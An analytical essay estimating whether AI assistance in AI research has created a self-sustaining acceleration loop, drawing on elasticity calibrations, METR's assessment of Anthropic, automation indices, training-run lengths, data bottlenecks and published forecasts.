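Labs rarely publish how much each shortage slows them, but outsiders can try to estimate the strength of the whole loop. In a first attempt in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI's help with research was not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating on its own, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a marked speed-up at that company. Both findings can be true, because a loop can speed up progress considerably without being strong enough to keep it accelerating.

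### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, and their product is the size of the improvement that comes out of one pass round the loop, relative to the one that went in. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

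They use a value of 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The estimate for research effort is based on the growth of the leading labs' staff and of the world's stock of AI chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute goes with about 4.5 more points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so one extra point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. As an elasticity, this third factor is about 6.5. Its value depends on the capability scale, but a different scale would change the second factor in the opposite direction and leave the product the same.

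If the other two factors are 1 and 6.5, the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. At a return of 1, the next point takes about 15 per cent more research, so the loop sustains itself only if each point adds enough research to produce the next. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

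There is almost no direct evidence on how much each point raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In a survey for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain over that range is about 9 per cent per point. With this estimate, the product of the three factors is about 0.56.

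A loop of this strength dies out without growth in other inputs, such as chips, but it more than doubles the long-run effect of adding chips. If extra chips raise the index by one point, the improved AI then adds 0.56 points through its effect on research, which leads to another 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points.

### How far to trust the estimate

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. Changing one assumption at a time shows how rough it is:

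| Assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| Original values | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 0.38 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| AI makes staff four times as productive, but they provide only a third of research effort | 0.19 |

Only the estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year puts the loop above the threshold. It is one of the published estimates for the whole process of building a model, but it fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency had also grown tenfold a year, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year, but Claude took at least a year to gain 16. Threefold growth in efficiency fits much better, implying 16 to 18 points a year. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's training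 compute may have grown more slowly than the industry's.

The other changes all lower the product, and there is a case for each. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because AI labour was probably still a small part of research spending and their efficiency figure dates from 2024. But if AI has recently added a lot of research effort and efficiency has not grown faster to match, the return to research is lower than they assume.

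The fourfold gain is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even if the figure were accurate, it would only measure how fast people finish their own tasks, and research also depends on chips. By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If people's contribution to research matches their share of the cost, making everyone four times as productive would raise total research effort by only about 60 per cent.

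In the September 2026 guest essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the last row of the table.

A second method uses estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute instead of surveys. These estimates imply that one more index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this by AI labour's share of research spending gives the rise in total research effort. To reach the threshold, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending, and practically all of it at the lower estimate. Nobody outside the labs knows the actual share. The trade-off estimates date from 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues had to combine two studies that used different tasks and generations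 of models.

However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR in 2026 that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, a doubling meets the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model is less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, or less than about 1.5 points better if staff provide only a third of research effort. These figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, so I would not put much weight on the exact multiple, but the direction agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that each point is becoming more valuable.

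### What AI systems do in the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

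Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at automation level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

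An obvious weakness is that Claude rated itself. The scale can also make steady progress look sudden, because a somewhat better model that needs a little less supervision may move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. And the share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster staff work. Even if the 26 per cent had taken up 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, staff would finish their work only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be smaller, because people still supervise these tasks, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the others.

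Code has similar problems as a measure. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Code merged per engineer per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But an engineer who can get code with almost no effort may use a lot more of it for small gains.

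OpenAI's results are more sobering. The company grouped research tasks by how long a person would need for them and recorded how often its models finished them with and without human help. Naam notes that even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026 they completed tasks of roughly 15 minutes alone 80 per cent of the time, and that the result for July was about the same.

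On METR's coding tasks, by contrast, Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take people about three hours. Using an Epoch AI rule of thumb that task length doubles with every five index points, Naam calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times the estimate from OpenAI's own data. He concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than one would infer from benchmarks.

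The gap is large enough to matter, but it could have several causes. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a colleague's request often depends on things nobody wrote down. Researchers may also step in when the model would eventually have succeeded. And if they give better models harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

Suppose a model with an 86 per cent success rate is given a day's project made up of 32 tasks of 15 minutes each. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it would complete the whole project less than 1 per cent of the time. If a researcher steps in on one task in seven, the same model could do most of the work. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence against a loop that runs without people, but much weaker evidence against one in which AI greatly speeds people up.

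Tests of AI's research judgement have given mixed results. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about the next step in a research project with those of its own researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In a 2026 study of four autonomous research attempts, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found that language models were weak both at choosing what to do and at carrying it out. Models tend to do best where a score quickly shows whether a change has worked, as one would expect if they learned mainly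 from tasks with reliable graders.

### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Steady progress on the Epoch index is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the labs' inputs were growing so fast. In the calibration, four- to fivefold growth in training compute adds 9 to 10 points a year, and threefold growth in efficiency adds about 7. Even those 7 points required research effort to triple. A straight line on the index could therefore mean either that AI contributed almost nothing or that it contributed more each year, enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. But the line is evidence against the loop having been well above the threshold for years, because progress would then have sped up visibly.

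In May 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that it was too early to tell. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months later. Closely spaced releases can look like an acceleration even if the underlying trend has not changed. In September, Naam still saw no sign of faster progress.

METR then obtained better evidence from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Its team examined benchmark results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth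 in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The newsletter writer thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased internal models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, though someone who looks only at public models can still argue this. Naam could therefore have read the public charts correctly and still missed an acceleration.

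The size of the acceleration at Anthropic is much less certain than its existence. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress in broad capabilities may not have sped up as much. Although employees thought they were 12 times as productive, the models were improving only about twice as fast. The employees greatly overestimated the gain, or something other than their own work limited progress, or probably both.

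If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the pace without its extra help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. In the model behind the calibration, a loop with a constant product *p* eventually multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − *p*) if compute and staff keep growing steadily. A factor of 1.6 corresponds to a product of about 0.4, while the estimated product of 0.56 would give a factor of 2.3. METR's result is therefore about what a loop below the threshold would produce. This check is rough because progress takes time to settle at a new rate and AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025.

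One year is too short to tell whether the pace has settled at a higher level or will keep rising. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace even if the company stopped adding chips and staff, but no leading lab has tried that. METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, which would strengthen the loop. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

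Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public must rely on METR's judgement for the most important part of the argument.

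### Whether data or tasks are the limit

None of these measurements shows that data or training tasks are what limits the loop. The calibration couldn't show this even with better numbers, because it has no separate term for data. The value of 6.5 comes from comparing models with different amounts of training compute, and models trained with more compute have usually had more data as well. Some of the gain attributed to compute may therefore come from data. If data accounted for half the gain and then stopped growing, the value would fall to 3.25 and the threshold would rise from 15 to about 31 per cent per point. At 9 per cent per point, the product would be 0.28.

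To find out, researchers would need to know how much the labs spend on data and what they get for it. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of that spending. They suggest that the labs publish it, or that researchers estimate part of it using figures from companies that sell data to the labs. Even a good total would not be enough, because a lab might spend heavily on training tasks either because good ones are scarce or because they are an unusually cheap way to improve a model. Researchers would learn more from knowing whether each additional dollar spent on tasks improves models less than it did a year ago, and whether the same dollar spent on chips would improve them more.

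Evidence about total costs has the same problem. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending. This supports the view that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't show whether the extra money went on chips, data or people, or which of these would have been hardest to do without.

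METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next year. That is the most direct evidence against an imminent shortage of data or tasks, at least at Anthropic. But according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. A year is also too short to settle the question, because a lab can have enough tasks for its next few models and still run short when faster progress uses them up more quickly.

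Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, while the supply of data for later training might grow more easily and AI could help produce it. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more reinforcement learning environments than exist now. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has answers that a lab can check, and that AI systems have quickly overtaken people wherever they could practise thousands of times. His argument is plausible for the parts of AI research that a short experiment can score. But it is a forecast, and the number of environments has never been the main difficulty, since models can already produce useless ones in bulk.

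In METR's earlier experiment, an AI agent soon stopped finding ways to speed up the training of a small language model. At first, its speed-ups cost less than human labour, which METR estimated from interviews with contributors at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agent had an automatic measure of success and could keep experimenting, so neither a missing grader nor a lack of chips explains why it stalled. It seems to have run out of ideas that were easy for it to find, which hints that such ideas may run out first.

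This matters for a second loop that the 0.56 doesn't include, in which AI makes models cheaper to run and the lab uses the savings to run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total over the threshold even when the main loop alone doesn't reach it. But it adds very little if extra AI researchers soon stop finding anything new. The test was a single run, and a better-trained agent might have kept going. Training that agent could require harder research tasks than today's, in which case a shortage of tasks would still be part of the explanation.

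*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the existing evidence as insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research. Almost all of it depends on what companies choose to release. They have released even less about data and training tasks than about chips and staff.

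## From a bottleneck to a number of years

Outsiders can't tell which input limits the labs most, but they can work out how long a given shortage would last from how much more of the scarce input the loop requires and how fast the supply grows. For example, the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues project would require about 17 times as much text under the square-root rule. If the supply grew by 3 per cent a year, as text on the web does, reaching that amount would take about 96 years. If the supply doubled every year, it would take a little over four years. If AI systems could produce useful text as fast as the loop uses it, there would be no delay.

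### How one slow part limits the whole

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for a system with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the efficiency of the whole system, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the parts. In the earlier example of two steps that use equal resources, A₁ and A₂ both start at 1 and A is 0.5. Raising A₂ to 100 brings A to 0.99, just under double.

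If AI can improve only A₂, the self-improvement loop weakens as it runs. At the start, a 1% increase in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. Once A₂ reaches 100, the same increase raises A by only 0.01%. The loop may therefore accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

The formula can also be used to estimate how many years an improvement will take. Suppose a lab wants to make the whole system ten times as efficient, which means raising A from 0.5 to 5. A₁ then has to reach at least 5, however good A₂ becomes. If human researchers improve A₁ by 10 per cent a year, this takes about 17 years. If they triple it every year, it takes about a year and a half. The speed of the AI-assisted part hardly affects either figure, so a forecaster who measures only that part can be wrong by more than a decade.

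### Solomonoff's model and the limit on it

The best-known argument for a very short timescale is a 1985 model by Solomonoff, which Ord describes. In this model, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total, so computer speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

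The conclusion depends on every part of the work getting faster. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, because manufacturing the new chips takes that long. The first four doublings take the same time as before, and the fifth ends exactly four years after the start. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast, and from then on their speed rises 16-fold every year, which is still much faster than they have ever improved. Even with the three-month minimum, the model is optimistic, because the real chip industry has needed ever more people and money to keep up its pace.

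Ord turns this into a theorem about generation time. AI capability reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times, added together, come to a finite total, as two years plus one year plus half a year and so on do.
- The gains in capability, added together, have no limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes one month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each round. If the times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, capability can reach infinity in a finite time even with small and diminishing gains, provided that the gains add up without limit.

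Most economic models of the loop leave this out because they assume that each improvement starts helping immediately. Ord compares the loop to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back to the microphone. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI development can take months. In a smooth model where the rate of improvement grows with the square of capability, capability becomes infinite in finite time. If the same improvements arrive in rounds of fixed length, capability grows faster than any exponential but stays finite.

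In practice, the theorem rules out less than it seems to. The loop whose cycle times shrink too slowly would still complete more than 12,000 cycles in its first ten months. Ord himself warns that AI could be dangerous even if the loop only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, because society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### How long training takes

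The most obvious lower limit on generation time is the length of a training run. Chan and colleagues estimate that current runs take three months or more, and Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

Training runs should stop getting longer fairly soon. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) explain that a lab that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake one that started too early, so they expected runs to stay below 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI has since estimated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that labs will reach this limit around 2027 (with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so reaching the limit could slow that growth unless labs use more chips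 at once.

Faster progress makes shorter runs more attractive. In a simple version of the argument, a run keeps the chips and methods it started with, while the best available ones improve at a steady rate. The ideal run lasts as long as it takes for the best available ones to become about 2.7 times as good. That is a little over five months if they improve tenfold a year, and about two and a half months if they improve a hundredfold. A self-improving lab would therefore have good reason to shorten its runs, so it would be a mistake to treat today's three months as a constant.

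Still, some minimum time per generation probably remains, and even a modest one has a large effect. Suppose the loop runs ten times and the first generation takes six months.

| Change in generation time | Tenth generation | All ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cycle halves each time | About 9 hours | 12 months |
| Three months stay fixed and the rest halves | Just over 3 months | 36 months |
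| Nothing gets faster | 6 months | 60 months |

The fixed part is only half of the first cycle, yet it triples the total to 36 months. That may still be very fast, depending on how much each generation improves. If each of the ten generations doubles algorithmic efficiency, the total gain is about a thousandfold, or tenfold a year, which is no faster than the highest current estimate. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the gap between successive frontier models at one to two years. If each generation is as big a step as that, ten of them in 36 months would compress 10 to 20 years of progress into three.

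Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, made two estimates of how much retraining slows an acceleration once AI does all the research. In the first, efficiency has to double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. One more doubling of efficiency lets a lab train an equally good model in half the time, so it needs six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

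The second estimate, from a spreadsheet model, is much larger. It assumes that the first AI system that can do all the research takes 100 days to train. Efficiency then goes to infinity after about 16 months, compared with about 5 months if no retraining were needed. If the first system takes only 30 days to train, the 16 months fall to about 10. The two estimates differ mainly because the first assumes that labs will have gradually shortened their training runs as progress sped up, while the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives before they have done so. Retraining therefore causes a longer delay if the breakthrough is sudden.

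Forethought calls this a rough research note, and Ord's theorem rules out the infinite endpoint if retraining has a minimum length. The result is useful for the months before that point. A lab can also improve an existing model through further reinforcement learning, better tools or cheaper inference, without repeating pretraining. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such workarounds can achieve. Ord doubts that the shortest loops can achieve much by themselves. An AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, but the gains will probably soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

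It would help to know how long each stage takes inside the labs now. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### When data makes every round longer

A shortage of data could also add time to every round. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between having too little data of a familiar kind, having data that isn't good enough, and having no data for some skill. Like Ho and colleagues, it predicts that better algorithms will make up for a fixed amount of data, and it adds that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Millidge's objection applies here too, and the essay acknowledges that much of the measured progress may have come from better data.

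Quality is a more serious problem. Labs have so far improved their data largely by collecting what people already know, for example by paying experts for worked solutions or building tasks from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to make examples better than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, because an AI system can think longer about an example and setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it. But making such examples takes more compute than copying an expert.

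New methods also have little written about them. Today's models learned how the transformer works from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, the next model will have only a few papers to learn from, and today's models learn poorly from so little. The lab could have AI systems write a large and varied set of examples, but that would take time and compute. Forethought calls this extra work the paradigm tax. It would disappear once models could learn a new idea from as few examples as people need.

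The essay argues that these limits slow the loop but don't stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Forethought uses an illustrative figure in which data makes every doubling of efficiency take 50 per cent longer. At that rate, the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues project would take about 26 months instead of 17, but each doubling would still take only 76 per cent as long as the one before.

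But if the handicap grows, making each doubling about a third harder than the one before, it cancels the acceleration completely, and nine doublings would take about 40 months. Forethought has no measurement showing that the handicap stays constant. There is also some reason to expect it to grow, because more capable systems may need longer projects to learn from, and a single grade at the end provides little information however long the project was. However, the essay points out that data has already come close to the level of human experts in many fields. If progress there hasn't slowed, the handicap may be small.

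Forethought takes more seriously the related problem that some algorithms help mainly when training compute grows. If holding compute constant halved the rate of progress, the return to research would also halve, and all the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use would fall below the threshold of 1. Forethought counts this as a compute bottleneck and accepts that it could very plausibly block an explosion driven by software alone.

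A lack of data could also delay the start of the acceleration. AI has plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that shows how a good researcher chooses an experiment. Forethought thinks labs may have to record researchers' screens or build training tasks for most parts of AI research before AI can do all of it. If that takes two years, the acceleration starts two years later but is no slower once it begins.

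### Phases and ceilings

Ord expects these limits to take effect at different times. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls and the growth rate itself rises. Once generation time can't fall much further, capability grows exponentially again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

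Growth is faster than exponential only while generation time is falling, and that period could end long before AI reaches any ceiling. A forecaster who sees the growth rate level off might conclude that the explosion has failed, when AI is still improving at the loop's maximum rate. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and read accelerating growth as a path to infinity. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would stay finite however long that trend continued.

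Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even perfect reasoning can't replace every experiment or predict a chaotic system. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of other kinds of algorithm. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, especially what people don't put into words. Progress could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started the loop. If so, explosions that began from different systems could end at very different levels.

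Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, before it reaches effective limits. At a recent rate of about tenfold a year, that would take 6 to 16 years. If progress were ten times faster throughout, it would take 7 to 19 months. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the limits. But even the low end is a millionfold gain, so on this estimate the limits would not prevent a large explosion.

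### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of AI progress often give dates for different events. Chan and colleagues, for instance, write that tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI systems will complete AI research projects that take people months. This is a different event from an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI compressing years of progress into months or less.

The mid-2028 date comes from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024 and doubled about every seven months before that. If a system can handle tasks of one working day in September 2026, it needs six doublings to reach three months of full-time work. It would get there in March 2028 at the recent rate and in March 2030 at the older one. A shortage of training tasks that slowed progress to the older rate would therefore delay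 this milestone by two years. The extrapolation can't predict such a shortage, because extending the trend means assuming that labs will keep finding whatever they need to continue it.

Ord also objects to using task length in this way because it resembles the average time between failures, a common measure of a machine's reliability. If a system stopped making mistakes on the tasks in the test, its measured task length would become infinite, but it could still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas. A forecast based on task length may therefore be right about long software projects but wrong about research.

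Building enough chips takes time too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* starts from OpenAI's stock of compute, worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But the paper estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a cluster and using it, which moves the date to around 2035. This five-year delay applies mainly to a lab's total stock of chips. A lab could still increase the size of its training runs faster than the stock grows by giving them a larger share of it.

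| Forecast | Event | Time | Includes data or training tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, extrapolation | AI completes months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | No |
| Chan and colleagues, growth model | AI progress is ten times as fast | About 17 months after full automation | No |
| Forethought, spreadsheet | Efficiency becomes infinite in the model | About 16 months after full automation | No |
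| Epoch AI | A trillion-dollar cluster exists | Around 2035 | No |

All four forecasts could be right, even though the last date may look like a reply to the first. AI might complete long research projects in 2028, while full automation takes several more years and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in 2035. The durations in the middle rows can't be converted to calendar dates without a prediction of when full automation will happen.

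None of these models has a separate term for data, although past trends already reflect the data that labs obtained. In its essay on data, Forethought writes that if data quality becomes harder to improve during an explosion, many forecasts, including the essay author's own, have been too aggressive. I think this is the most important correction, but nobody has enough evidence to say how many months to add.

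Some forecasts give a probability without modelling each input. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI", its term for a transformatively capable system, will exist by early 2027. It gives this a probability of about 6 per cent, but calls such a system plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. An overall probability should allow for a shortage of data, along with everything else that might go wrong, but readers can't see how much of the doubt comes from data.

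### What AI researchers expect to run short

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from frontier labs, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Constraints that could limit automated AI research came up in 16 of the interviews, with compute raised in 11 and data in 5.

These are counts of mentions, so they don't show how serious the researchers thought each shortage was. Some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. One lab researcher saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". On that view, a lack of data would cap how far self-improvement could go, however many years it ran.

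Fifteen of the researchers also distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, because a model can produce many but may not recognise the few good ones. Another researcher expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could evaluate their own answers.

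People at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Lab researchers have seen more internal evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, and the labs tend to attract people who already expect rapid progress. The interviews can't separate these effects. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited took part, including 10 found through personal contacts and recommendations. The first author alone sorted the recurring themes, so nobody checked how consistently another reader would have counted them. All the interviews took place before the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

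### How earlier predictions have fared

Dated predictions of an explosion have a poor record so far. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and in 2003 Solomonoff expected a singularity within 20 years. Neither arrived in time. Both had identified a possible mechanism, but predicting a date also requires knowing how long each step takes.

Predictions about scarce inputs have been more accurate when they concerned the input itself. The 2022 forecast of the amount of good text was roughly right. Sevilla and colleagues' limit of 14 to 15 months on the length of training runs has also held, although current runs are so much shorter that they barely test it.

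Predictions that a scarce input would stop progress have been less accurate. Language models did without the hand-entered knowledge that Lenat and his colleagues thought machines needed. But that shortage lasted about three decades, so a 1985 prediction that it would last at least twenty years would have been right. Readers who took the 2022 text forecast to mean that AI would stall were wrong. Forethought thinks that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been if labs had had more good text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques made up for the loss.

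These few cases are not a fair sample, because famous predictions are easier to find than forgotten ones and many sceptics give no date. Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns, for example, gives no date, so it is harder to disprove than Good's prediction, but it is not better supported. A former lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that events had disproved the objections people raised two and four years earlier. That is one person's recollection, and people who work at a lab may be less likely to remember the objections that proved correct.

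Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 will be the next one tested. If it fails, that will be evidence against the method or judgement behind the date, but only weak evidence against an explosion in the 2030s. The Redwood researcher gives the prediction a 94 per cent chance of failing, yet expects equally capable systems within ten years.
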